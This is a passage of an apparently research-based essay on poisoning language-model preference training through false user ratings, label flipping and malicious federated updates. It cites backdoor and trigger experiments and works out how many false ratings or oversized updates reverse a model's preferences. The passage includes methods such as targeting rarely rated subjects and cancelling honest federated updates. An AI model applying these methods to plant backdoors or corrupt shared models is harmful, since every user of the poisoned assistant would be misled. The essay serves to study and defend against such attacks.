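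Both tested models learned the preference almost perfectly. Before training, Pythia-2.8B gave the attacker's response a higher probability than the alternative in 6.5% of the poisoned pairs, and afterwards in 98.7%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. But on new prompts about AI, Pythia wrote the negative response 30% of the time and Qwen 7%, up from 1% for each.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because DPO trains on the difference between two responses. A model can meet that objective by making the rejected response less likely, without making the chosen one likely enough to write. Suppose the chosen response stays at a probability of one in a million while the rejected one falls from one in a thousand to one in ten million. The attacker's response is now the likelier of the two, so a multiple-choice test would record a complete success, even though the model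 will still almost never produce that response. This is a good reason to give the open-ended results in *LLM Hypnosis* more weight than the multiple-choice ones.

### From the experiment to a deployed assistant

The study tunes the language model directly on the rated text, so each thumbs-up raises the probability of the false sentence itself. Meta's chatbot learned from love reactions through a separate reward model, which could make the attack harder. A reward model can only reinforce a sentence that the language model already writes in reply to the training prompts. If the assistant never describes a wag as an animal, the reward model can't reinforce that description, even if it would score it highly. An insecure setting that the assistant already uses occasionally would be easier to reinforce.

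A reward model can also learn something other than what a rater meant. Nie and colleagues found that the balance of positive and negative ratings on Meta's AI characters varied greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model trained to predict a thumbs-up could therefore do well by recognising the type of conversation while ignoring the quality of the reply. An attacker's ratings might likewise teach a reward model a crude cue that never affects ordinary users, or one that affects more of them than the attacker intended.

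An earlier experiment did include a reward model. In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied malicious users who supplied prompts but no ratings. Some of the prompts drew out toxic responses that the reward model scored highly. When these prompts made up 1% of the data, the language model's toxicity score was up to twice as high whenever a chosen trigger word appeared. So a reward model doesn't reliably block an attacker who has only a prompt box. But the attack exploited existing mistakes in the reward model, and the experiment didn't show that false ratings can create new ones.

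Nor does *LLM Hypnosis* test personal adapters, which might absorb some of the attacker's influence. Its single LoRA adjustment serves everyone.

Model size is another uncertainty. Seven billion parameters is small for a commercial assistant, and the results cover only a handful of false claims and one coding flaw. The nearest evidence from a larger model concerns a different attack. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) examines a malicious contributor to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. With only 50 poisoned examples, Qwen2.5-14B reproduced other contributors' data almost word for word 3.71 times as often as without them. A model twice the size can therefore be sensitive to one contributor, but this attacker aimed to extract data and did not use ratings.

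No independent team appears to have repeated the KTO experiment, and no provider appears to have responded to it publicly. Hilel and colleagues contacted the major providers before publication and acknowledge that private filters may already stop the attack. They describe the changes as persistent, but in their experiments they trained a model once and then tested it, so it is unknown whether a later round of honest feedback would remove the falsehood.

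The main experiment's biggest assumption is that the operator would accept all 200 of one person's ratings and let them make up a tenth of the training data. Two hundred would be only 0.2% of the love reactions that Meta trained on, and the study can't establish whether the attack's success depends on the number or the share of poisoned examples. If an operator trained on a sample of one in 50 of the ratings it collected, the attacker would have to submit about 10,000 to get 200 into the training set. A limit on ratings per account would prevent that unless the attacker had enough fake accounts.

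## How many false preferences does it take to corrupt a shared reward model?

Rando and Tramèr found in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) that poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to make a reward model favour harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret word. They had to poison 3% to 5% of the data to change the language model trained on the reward model's scores. Neither figure is a general threshold, because the number of false ratings an attacker needs seems to depend less on the size of the dataset than on how many honest ratings contradict the false ones.

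### Counting votes

Suppose that 100 honest users compare the same two answers, A and B, and 70 choose A. If nothing else affects the two scores, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability of choosing A matches the 70% who did. The gap between the scores is then

$$\log\frac{70}{30} \approx 0.85.$$

Twenty false ratings for B change the count to 70 for A and 50 for B, and cut the reward gap to about 0.34. With 41 false ratings, B leads 71 to 70 and the model ranks it first.

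If $n$ honest users rate a pair and a fraction $p$ of them choose A, reversing the result takes just over $n(2p-1)$ false ratings. If 70 of 100 honest users choose A, an attacker needs 41 false ratings. If seven of ten do, five are enough. The attacker supplies about 30% of the ratings in both cases, but rarely rated subjects are the easiest to attack because they require fewer false ratings. Someone who wants to change how an assistant compares two popular phones may have to outweigh thousands of opinions, while someone promoting a local dentist might face almost none. Attackers also need fewer false ratings when honest users disagree. If the 100 users had split 55 to 45, 11 false ratings would have reversed the result.

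The attacker can do damage well before that point. In the exact solution to the language model's standard training objective, the odds of writing A rather than B are the starting model's odds multiplied by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the starting model gives each half the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The trained model would give answer B about once in 4,800 replies with the honest ratings alone, and about once in 30 after 20 false ratings. Real training doesn't reach this solution exactly, but a modest change in a score can still cause a large change in behaviour.

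Changing an existing label is worth two added ratings, because it takes a vote from A and gives one to B. In the first example, changing 21 labels achieves the same result as adding 41 new ones. Many of the experiments below change labels, so an attacker who can only add ratings may need a higher percentage than they report.

In a real reward model, ratings of similar prompts and answers also affect a pair's scores, so honest ratings on neighbouring subjects help protect a subject too. The count assumes that every rating has equal weight, but with LoRe's averaging, the result depends more on the number of accounts than on the number of ratings.

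### Why the language model is harder to change than the reward model

Rando and Tramèr studied a malicious annotator who wanted to plant a backdoor, a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger word. The annotator writes harmful requests that include the trigger, then marks the more harmful of two answers as better. A trigger is the extreme case of a rare subject, because no honest annotator uses it and every rating of a prompt that contains it comes from the attacker.

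The researchers simulated this by editing some of the roughly 42,500 comparisons in a public dataset from Anthropic. Their unpoisoned reward model, with seven billion parameters, scored the safer answer higher in about 73% of test pairs. After they poisoned 212 comparisons, or 0.5%, its accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell to 42.5%. It fell only to 49.1% when they poisoned just the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness, and to 54.4% when they poisoned just conversations about murder. At 5% poisoning, accuracy was 28%, almost as low as if the model had reversed all its judgements. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 74% at every level of poisoning, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the attack.

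The researchers then used the poisoned reward models to train language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The backdoor appeared at both sizes only when they had poisoned 5% of the data, about 2,100 comparisons. At 3%, it appeared in the smaller model if reinforcement learning went through the prompts twice, or if all the poisoned conversations were about murder, though then it worked mainly on that topic.

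The two thresholds differ partly because accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, not by how much. A reward model that scores the harmful answer slightly higher fails the accuracy test, but such a small difference does little to change the language model's behaviour. In the experiment, more poisoning made the reward model's wrong judgements both more frequent and more confident.

The attacker also has less control over the second stage. The annotator labels the answers that train the reward model, but can't write or label the answers that the language model produces later, which are the only ones reinforcement learning can reward. More poisoning also helped in this stage, because Rando and Tramèr reused the same prompts in both stages, so the language model trained on more prompts containing the trigger. They describe this reuse as a crucial assumption. A provider that used new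 prompts for the second stage would presumably be harder to attack.

A similar gap appears with DPO. Wu and colleagues' models learned the attacker's preference almost completely but acted on it far less often. In the same paper, supervised fine-tuning was far more sensitive to poisoning: 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 made a three-billion-parameter model label at least 99% of new texts about AI as negative. The comparison is rough because that was a classification task, which is easier to poison than open-ended writing. The researchers also ran each DPO experiment only once.

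The poisoned DPO data also raised one model's helpfulness score from 58.2% to 76.5%. This would help an attacker, because a developer who judged the data by that score would have a reason to keep it.

### Choosing which labels to change

A small number of well-chosen false labels can change a model's behavior more than the same number chosen at random. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) reversed 5% of the labels in a safety dataset to make a model write longer answers. Their method, RankPoison, starts with pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter answer, keeps those whose two answers an unpoisoned reward model scores about equally, and reverses the ones with the largest difference in length. The resulting model wrote a longer answer than the unpoisoned one 73.1% of the time, compared with 57.1% when the researchers picked at random from the pairs where the shorter answer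 was preferred. The reward model's accuracy on safety fell by only about one percentage point.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, show what each reversed label contributes. If the model's margin for an honest choice is $m$, that choice has an error term of $\sigma(-m)$. The opposite choice has an error term of $\sigma(m)$ and pushes the parameters in the opposite direction. Reversing the label therefore changes the gradient by an amount proportional to

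$$\sigma(-m) + \sigma(m) = 1.$$

When DPO trains a model with fixed features and learned weights, each reversed label shifts the gradient by $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' features. The shift doesn't depend on the margin between the answers or on anything else the model has learned so far.

Training converges where the total gradient is zero. At the model the attacker wants, the honest data produce a gradient $g$ that points back towards the honest model, so the contributions of the reversed labels must add up to $-g$. If no answer's feature vector is longer than one, each reversal contributes a vector of length at most $2\beta$, and the attacker needs at least $\|g\|/(2\beta)$ reversals.

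The same reasoning applies to the 100 votes. When the two scores are equal, each rating has an error term of one half, so the 70 ratings for A outweigh the 30 for B by $35 - 15 = 20$. Reversing a rating from A to B reduces this difference by one, so 20 reversals produce a tie and the next one puts B ahead. Adding a rating for B reduces it by only one half, so a tie takes 40 added ratings.

The effect of reversing preferences also depends on whether the reversals push in the same direction. If each reversal shifts the gradient by one unit, 100 of them on nearly identical pairs can shift it by almost 100 units. On pairs whose features are unrelated, they shift it by only about ten units, the square root of 100. Yang and colleagues use this to derive conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can reach a particular target. An attacker does best by concentrating on one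 subject, where the false labels reinforce one another.

Their experiments tested the search for labels, not the smallest attack that would corrupt a working assistant. In one test with 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, both algorithms found exactly the seven reversals (14%) that the researchers had planted. The models had fixed features, so the result doesn't provide a threshold for full language models.

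Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how many of an attack's false labels are redundant. In a reward model with fixed features, let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$, and let $\theta_i$ be 1 if the label favours the first answer and 0 otherwise. The fitted weights depend on the labels only through the sum

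$$\sum_i \theta_i \Delta_i.$$

This sum has one entry per feature, no matter how many comparisons the dataset contains. When comparisons greatly outnumber features, many different sets of labels give nearly the same sum and so nearly the same reward model. An attacker can then replace one set of false labels with a smaller set that has nearly the same effect.

Kusaka and colleagues applied this to the RankPoison attack, using three language models trained with DPO. On a dataset of 73,907 comparisons, they needed 8% to 13% fewer reversed labels. On a dataset of 160,800, they needed 20% to 30% fewer, which reduced the poisoned share from 5% to between 3.5% and 4%. On a dataset of 3,820, which is fewer than the number of features in some of the models, they needed just as many reversed labels as before.

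Choosing the labels more carefully reduced the number of false labels this attack needed by less than a third, and thousands were still necessary. The attack with fewer false labels was also sometimes weaker. For Phi-3.5-mini on the largest dataset, the average increase in answer length fell from 55% to 27%. In theory, an attack could need far fewer false labels when the features themselves can change during training, as they do in a full language model, but Kusaka and colleagues consider that worst case too pessimistic to describe practice.

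### Does a larger model resist better?

In the most extensive comparison, *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned the DPO training of 21 language models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. In one attack, they rewrote the preferred answer in 3% of the pairs to mention a target, such as Tesla or Starbucks, and added a short trigger to the prompt. They then measured how much more often the trained model mentioned the target when a new prompt contained the trigger.

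Model size did not consistently predict the attack's effect. Across four targets, mentions of the target rose by an average of 8 percentage points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 78 points in the largest. In Llama 2, the larger model was less affected, with a rise of 67 points at 7 billion parameters and 12 points at 13 billion. The effect also varied by target. The same attack on Llama-3-8B raised mentions of Donald Trump by 86 points and mentions of Tesla by less than 6 points.

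A second attack reversed labels to make the models worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. With 5% of the data poisoned, helpfulness scores fell by between 21% and 58% when the trigger was present, but honesty scores never fell by more than 12%. A threshold measured on one model and one behaviour is therefore little help in predicting the threshold for another.

Comparing triggers helps test the argument about rare subjects. With the same 3% of the data poisoned, the Tesla attack on Llama-3-8B gained about six points when the trigger was "What do you think?", seven when it was "please", and 94 when it was the out-of-place phrase "energy saving mode". Fu and colleagues observe that triggers tend to work better when they don't fit their context. Such phrases are presumably also rarer in the honest data, so fewer honest examples would oppose the attack.

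They also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%. For Tesla and Llama-3-8B, the frequency of mentions $f$ closely followed

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41,$$

where $r$ is the poisoned share. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model's behaviour. Their formula suggests something less alarming for this attack. It gives a frequency of 0.06% with no poisoning, 0.07% at a share of 0.1% and about 0.25% at 1%. The frequency then climbs steeply, to 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. A small amount of poison has a small effect here, but an operator who sees little change at 1% has no assurance about 4%.

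### A fixed share or a fixed number?

A large provider is much harder to attack if the attacker needs a fixed share of the data rather than a fixed number of examples. The 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed to change a language model would be 500,000 ratings in a dataset of ten million. If the attack depended on the number instead, about 2,100 ratings would still be enough.

The paper's results weakly suggest that the share of poisoned data matters more than the total number of poisoned examples. Two passes over the prompts at 3% poisoning gave the language model more triggered prompts in total than one pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. But the second pass only repeated the same prompts, and the reward model had also seen less poisoned data, so either could explain the difference.

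Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, approached the question mathematically. Their attacker knows everything about the training process and can invent any pair of responses. They calculate how many invented pairs are enough to install a chosen behaviour, and this number grows in proportion to the honest data. For single replies with a reward model, it is roughly

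$$7.2\, n\, \|\omega\|,$$

where $n$ is the number of honest pairs and $\|\omega\|$ is the length of the target reward model's weight vector. Unless that length is below about 0.14, the guarantee requires more invented pairs than there are honest ones.

This result is an upper bound. It proves that a number of pairs proportional to the dataset's size is enough for an attack, but fewer might also work. Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that an attacker needs that many. Nika and colleagues do prove a lower bound for DPO, but its formula subtracts the number of honest pairs, so for a large dataset it drops to zero and doesn't rule out even a very small attack.

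*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) provides the strongest evidence for a fixed number. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. In every case, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

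The researchers found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the Llama model's ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

None of these experiments used preference data. The models learned to imitate documents or example conversations, so each poisoned example directly raised the probability of the unwanted text. A false preference only raises one answer's score relative to another's, which doesn't guarantee that a model trained on those scores will write that answer.

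The fine-tuning result is also limited because Souly and colleagues increased only the number of unrelated, harmless instructions a hundredfold. The examples that most directly opposed the attack were harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals, and the training data always included exactly as many of these as poisoned examples. Unrelated data did little to dilute the attack, but the experiment did not test the effect of a hundredfold increase in opposing examples.

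The vote count suggests how both answers could be right. Ten million ratings about cooking don't change the 70-to-30 vote on a medical question, so the attacker still needs 41. If the honest ratings of that question double, the attacker needs 81. The required number would stay constant as unrelated data grow, but rise in proportion to honest data on the same subject. The gradient argument leads to the same conclusion if the model's features keep the subjects separate, because only honest ratings that conflict with the attacker's target add to $g$.

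No published experiment appears to have held the number of false preferences constant while adding honest ones, first on unrelated subjects and then on the attacked subject. The dilution test in *LLM Hypnosis* covered only unrelated feedback. Until someone tests the effect of adding honest feedback on the attacked subject, a provider would be unwise to assume that a large dataset protects its less popular subjects.

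If a provider trains on a random sample of fixed size, the sample contains fewer of the attacker's ratings as honest ratings accumulate, even if the attacker rates a subject that nobody else rates. But sampling reduces any honest ratings on that subject just as much, so it doesn't improve the ratio of honest to false ratings there.

### What the attackers could control

All of these attackers could set preference labels, and most had various other abilities that someone with only a rating button lacks.

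| Study | Chooses prompts | Writes responses | Searches the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Yes | No | Only in one variant |
| Wang and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Kusaka and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Fu and colleagues | Adds a trigger | In one of two attacks | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nika and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

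The annotator that Rando and Tramèr describe comes closest to a chatbot user who sees two answers and picks one. But the annotator compares answers from a model without safety training, which often writes a harmful answer that the annotator can pick. A deployed assistant would usually refuse, leaving the user to choose between two refusals. This obstacle doesn't apply to false ratings about products or writing style, because the assistant already produces acceptable answers on both sides.

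Attacks that only change labels still assume that the attacker can reach any comparison in the dataset, but a hired annotator sees only the comparisons assigned to them. An annotator who handles a tenth of the dataset would have to reverse half of their labels to reverse 5% of the total, which leaves little room to select the most useful pairs. The 57.1% that Wang and colleagues got from less selective reversals may therefore be a better guide than their 73.1%.

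Ordinary users have a further disadvantage because they can only add ratings, not replace other people's. If honest users have already rated the same answers, the vote count implies that a user submitting false ratings needs about twice as many as an attacker who can change labels. If nobody else has rated a subject, the first false rating decides which answer the model prefers.

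## What changes when users' devices send model updates instead of ratings?

If a server averages the updates it receives, one compromised device can outweigh all the honest ones, because nothing forces that device to compute its update from real ratings. A person with only a rating button can't do this in a single step, but may achieve the same result with enough false ratings. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a class of simple personalised models. ("Byzantine" is the security term for participants who may behave in any way.) Securing the software on users' devices therefore helps less than one might expect, and matters less than limiting each user's influence on the shared weights.

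### Federated averaging

Most federated systems build on federated averaging, which trains a shared model in rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. The server picks a random sample of clients and sends them the current shared weights.
2. Each client starts from those weights and takes a number of training steps on its own data.
3. Each client sends back its new weights. Its update is the difference between these and the weights it received.
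4. The server averages the new weights, and the result is the shared model for the next round.

If $\phi_r$ is the shared model in round $r$ and $u_m$ is the update from client $m$, an equal-weight average over $n$ clients gives

$$\phi_{r+1} = \phi_r + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} u_m.$$

A compromised client can send any $u_m$ it likes. Suppose that 100 clients take part in a round, and consider a single number in the model. The 99 honest clients each send +0.01. If the last client wants the opposite and sends −0.01, the average barely changes, to +0.0098. But if it sends −1.99, the average is

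$$\frac{99 \times 0.01 - 1.99}{100} = -0.01,$$

and the shared model moves exactly as far in the wrong direction as the honest clients wanted it to move in the right one. In general, if the honest clients' average update is $h$, a single client can make the overall average equal any value $t$ by sending $nt - (n-1)h$. The same calculation works for every number in the model at once.

The attacker has to outweigh only the clients in the current round. If the server had sampled ten clients instead of 100, an update of −0.19 would have been enough. The attacker needs a rough idea of what the others will send, but it can estimate this from how the shared model changed in the previous round, since the server sends out the model every round.

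The damage from one such update may not last, because honest clients start the next round from the damaged model and begin to correct it. If the server samples ten of 200 clients per round, each client takes part once in 20 rounds on average, so an attacker with a single device needs the luck to be sampled often or near the end of training.

### FedBis: learning preferences without collecting them

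Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, applied federated averaging to people's choices between responses. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their simpler method, FedBis, trains a selector instead of a reward model. The selector reads a prompt and two responses in a single pass and answers "A" or "B". A reward model has to score the two responses separately and keep both calculations in memory while it learns from the comparison, which is a burden for a phone.

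Each device shows its user two answers to each of their questions and records which one they pick. The device trains the selector on every pair twice, once in each order, so the selector can't learn to favour whichever answer comes first. The server averages the selectors from a sample of devices and repeats this for 500 rounds.

The server does the remaining steps without the users. It has the language model write several responses to each of the server's own prompts, then uses the selector to pick the better response in every possible pair, so four responses give six pairs. Finally, it trains the language model with DPO on the selector's choices.

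Wu, Liu and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, divided among 53 simulated clients, one for each annotator. Before training, an automatic judge rated Llama 2 7B's summaries above human-written ones 76.8% of the time. Training with FedBis raised this to 91.9%. When clients instead trained the language model directly with DPO and the server averaged the results, the rate hardly changed, at 77.0%.

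A selector with only half a billion parameters raised the same language model to 89.6%, which makes the selector an attractive target for an attacker. In another experiment, the server used the selector to label responses to about 44,600 prompts, so a corrupted selector could mislabel a large dataset that the attacker had never seen.

Wu, Liu and colleagues recommend secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that gives the server only the combined result of the clients' updates, so it can't work out one person's preferences from their update. This would also hide the attack in the earlier example, because the server would receive only a total of −1.00, which 100 honest clients would also produce if each sent −0.01.

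### FedBiscuit: several selectors and a vote

Averaging works poorly when clients' preferences differ, and a language model trained against a single selector can learn to exploit the selector's mistakes. FedBiscuit, the second method in the same paper, addresses both problems by training three or five selectors on different groups of clients.

It first trains each selector for 50 rounds on randomly chosen clients. The server then sends every selector to every client. Each client tests the selectors on some of its own user's choices that it has set aside, and reports the errors. The server assigns the client to the selector with the lowest error. If one group becomes too large, the server moves some of its clients to their next-best selector, until the groups differ in size by at most one. Each group then trains only its own selector, and the server repeats the grouping every 50 or 100 rounds.

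When training ends, the selectors vote on each pair of responses, and the majority decides the label for DPO. The number of selectors is odd, so there are no ties.

Whether the groups helped depended on the task. On summaries, FedBis usually did better than FedBiscuit. Wu, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the annotators having met regularly to agree on standards. On general questions, where the 200 clients covered different subjects, Llama 2 7B beat GPT-4's answers 5.6% of the time with FedBiscuit and 5.3% with FedBis, a difference about as large as the margin of error.

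Kim (2026), in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, tested whether such groups help when each client later fine-tunes its own model, and found that they didn't. In one experiment, 40 simulated clients belonged to four groups with conflicting tastes. A single shared model began at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, while models trained on separate groups began higher. After about ten local training steps, clients that had started from the single model were ahead in all four groups. The single model also did better on a dataset of real annotators' choices. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep one shared model, even though it gives an attacker one target that reaches all users.

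### What an attacker in one group could reach

Neither study included malicious clients, so the following points are inferences from how FedBiscuit works.

The vote should limit the damage. An attacker who takes over one of three selectors can decide a label only when the other two disagree, so the attacker has the most influence on questions that divide honest users.

However, the attacker can probably choose which selector to corrupt. The server groups clients by the errors they report, and a compromised client can report false ones. Fake clients could report similar errors to gather in one group, or different errors to spread across several. Because the groups must stay about equal in size, many fake clients in one group could also push honest users out of the group that suits them best.

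A malicious client could also attack during the first 50 rounds, when any client may help to train any selector. In the experiment with 200 clients, ten took part in each round, so a given client had about a 92% chance of helping to train a given selector at least once before the server formed groups.

Even if each selector followed the majority of its group, the vote could make a takeover easier. With 200 clients and one selector, an attacker needs 101 clients for a majority. With five groups of 40, the attacker needs only 63, if 21 of them are in each of three groups. And because an average doesn't follow the majority, one client sending oversized updates in each of three groups might be enough.

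FedBiscuit keeps most of the old selector when only a few of a group's clients take part in a round. This reduces the effect of every update, but an attacker can compensate by sending a larger one. In Kim's description of the rule, a client's weight is also proportional to how much data it has. The largest client in the summary experiment held 14% of all the comparisons. If the server relies on clients to report these amounts, an attacker could gain weight by exaggerating its own.

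The selectors' votes train one language model, so any damage that gets past the vote reaches every user. In the design Kim tested, each client instead starts from its own group's model. A corrupted model would then mainly affect users whose tastes resemble those the attacker pretended to have.

A more recent design gives users another way to influence one another. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) represents each user's tastes as a list of 32 numbers inferred from the user's choices. The server averages the shared parameters with equal weights, as usual, but each client also sends a 256-byte summary of its user's tastes. The server passes these summaries to other clients, which use them as a first guess about their own users' tastes.

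This helps when each user has provided little data. With 100 clients and the language model Gemma-2B, the method won 60% of helpfulness comparisons against an untrained baseline, while FedBiscuit won 43%. A false summary could presumably distort the first guess, and users with few ratings would be most exposed because they rely on that guess the most. Each client learns which summaries to trust, which might limit the harm, but Koo and colleagues didn't test this.

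### Can false ratings do everything that a false update can?

Some security researchers consider arbitrary updates an unrealistic threat, particularly when trusted organisations run the devices, and think providers should worry mainly about false data. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that the distinction matters less than it seems, because false data can achieve the same results as arbitrary updates.

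They study a system in which every user $n$ has a complete personal model $\theta_n$, and there is one global model $\rho$ that all users share. Training minimises the joint loss

$$\sum_{n} \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \sum_{n} \mathcal{R}(\rho, \theta_n).$$

The first sum measures how badly each personal model fits its user's data $D_n$. The second is a penalty that grows as the personal models move away from the global one. The more data a user has, the further their personal model can move from the global model. In each round, the server sends out the global model, and each client adjusts its personal model and reports the gradient of its own penalty, which shows how to change the global model to reduce that penalty.

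A malicious user can interfere at three points:

- In data poisoning, the user invents a dataset and runs the official software on it.
- In a model attack, the user replaces the personal model with one made for the purpose, and computes everything else correctly.
- In a gradient attack, the user sends the server any gradient at all and can choose a new one in every round.

The paper's main theorem states that, in the long run, gradient attacks achieve no more than data poisoning, although they look the most dangerous because the attacker can react to other users. The theorem assumes that every user's loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum), that the server uses a constant step size, and that the system learns each user's preferences faithfully, in a sense explained below. Under these assumptions, an attacker can use gradients that settle to a fixed value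 to steer the global model to a chosen target if and only if some false dataset can bring the trained global model arbitrarily close to that target.

The proof turns the most flexible attack into the least flexible one in two steps. Once the attacker's gradients have settled, they exert a constant pull on the global model. Some personal model would exert the same pull, or very nearly the same. The attacker can therefore send that personal model's gradients instead and get the same result, which makes the attack a model attack.

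The second step uses the faithfulness condition. It requires that any honest user who supplies enough data will, with high probability, get a personal model as close as desired to the one they really prefer, whatever data the other users supply. This is the purpose of personalisation, and it gives people a reason to keep rating. But the system can't distinguish honest preferences from invented ones, so if the attacker labels a large dataset according to the personal model from the first step, the system will learn that model as faithfully as it would learn an honest user's preferences.

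Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that the condition holds for linear and logistic regression. The logistic case is relevant here because a Bradley–Terry model with fixed features is a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features.

The theorem also limits what a provider can gain from checking devices. A user who poisons data can hand over the whole dataset and prove that the software processed it correctly. Requiring proof that a device is running the official software would therefore stop the second and third attacks but not the first. Pooling ratings on the provider's own servers has the same limitation.

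Some evidence suggests that training on false data and manipulating model updates can have similar effects. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tests attacks that make a language model refuse to discuss a chosen topic. In one experiment, a tenth of the clients in a federated system training Llama 2 7B were malicious. When these clients trained on false data, the shared model refused 58.75% of requests on the topic. When they manipulated their updates, it refused about 66%. In another setup, refusals stayed below 10% with either method. The clients trained the model on examples rather than preferences, so these numbers may not carry over to reward models.

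### Why squaring the penalty matters

The theorem shows that an attacker can reach the same targets with false data as with false gradients. The penalty determines how far away those targets can be, so the theorem doesn't imply that every system is easy to attack.

One common choice is the squared distance, $\lambda\|\rho - \theta_n\|^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Its gradient with respect to the global model is

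$$2\lambda(\rho - \theta_n),$$

so a user pulls harder the further their personal model is from the global one, without limit. The server can't reject a gradient for being too large, because an honest user with sufficiently unusual tastes could have sent it.

When every user has supplied plenty of data, the squared penalty makes the global model the average of the personal models. The earlier arithmetic then applies to preferences as well as updates. Suppose a model consists of a single number, the score of a formal answer minus the score of a casual one. If the number is +0.01 in 99 users' personal models and −1.99 in the attacker's, it is −0.01 in the global model.

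Under the Bradley–Terry model, a value of 0.01 means the honest users choose the formal answer 50.25% of the time. The attacker only has to look like a user who chooses the casual answer 88% of the time, as many real users might. With a squared penalty, one user with a strong preference can outweigh 99 users with almost none.

If the honest users cared more, the attacker would have to appear much more extreme. If each of them leaned towards formal answers by a full point, and so chose them 73% of the time, the attacker would need a personal value of −199 to reverse the average. The attacker would need a very long time to convey such a preference through ordinary ratings, because even someone with a value of −10 would choose the casual answer practically every time. Pairs of answers that differ only slightly in formality could convey it faster, because choices between nearly equal options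 reveal how strong a preference is.

The alternative is to leave the distance unsquared, as $\lambda\|\rho - \theta_n\|$. The gradient then shows the direction in which the user wants the global model to move, but its length is always $\lambda$, however far apart the two models are, unless they coincide. The server can ignore any gradient longer than $\lambda$, because no honest client could have produced it.

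With this penalty, the global value in the example stays at +0.01. The attacker pulls one way with force $\lambda$, and the 99 others hold it in place. The global model is now a kind of median instead of an average. (The next section compares medians with other ways of combining updates.)

The unsquared penalty stops one user from having the influence of a hundred, but ten attackers together still have the influence of ten users. As in the earlier vote counts, a few attackers can therefore still decide a question on which honest users are almost evenly split.

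### Tests on handwritten digits

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested their theory on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each. One attacker wanted the global model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, with 9 becoming 0.

The attacker first sent false gradients. In each round, it estimated the total of the other users' gradients from the last change in the global model, then sent a gradient that would cancel that total and move the model to its target. The researchers prove that this works against the squared penalty if the loss is convex and smooth and the server takes small enough steps. In the experiment, the attack moved the global model to the target under the squared penalty but failed under the unsquared one.

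They then replaced the false gradients with false data. Under the squared penalty, 2,000 poisoned images from a single user, against 60,000 from the honest users, were enough to make the global model relabel the digits as the attacker wished.

This result depended on several favourable conditions. The researchers built images that the attacker's model could hardly classify, which are the most informative kind, and gave each one a probability for every digit instead of a single label. Many of these images had pixel values outside the normal range, so a simple check would have caught them. Training also started close to the expected final result, because it would otherwise have been slow. The experiment shows that training would eventually produce the poisoned model, but not that it would do so in a normal training run.

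An attacker restricted to normal pixel values needed about 100,000 images and faced only two honest users instead of ten. A limit on ratings per user would probably have stopped that version of the attack.

Theory supports the same conclusion. In linear regression with a squared penalty, a single false data point can set the global model to any value. But that point has to be enormous, and even larger when there are more users, so it would be easy to spot. The attacker can instead use many points of ordinary size, but the number needed grows with the square of the number of users, so an attack on ten times as many users takes a hundred times as many points.

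Personal models didn't fully protect the other users. In a further test, the attacker targeted the average of the other users' personal models instead of the global model. It had no direct access to these models but still changed how they labelled digits, because the penalty ties each of them to the global model, which the attacker could influence.

### How much error is unavoidable?

A better way of combining users' models can reduce an attacker's influence, but only up to a point. Farhadkhani and colleagues use their theorem to carry over known limits on resistance to false updates to the case of false data. They define the error as the distance between the global model and the average of the honest users' preferred models. If $F$ of $N$ users are attackers, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than

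$$\frac{F}{N-F}$$

times the widest disagreement between any two honest users. With ten attackers among 100 users, this is 10/90, or about 11%. With 25 attackers it is a third, and with 50 no guarantee of this kind is possible.

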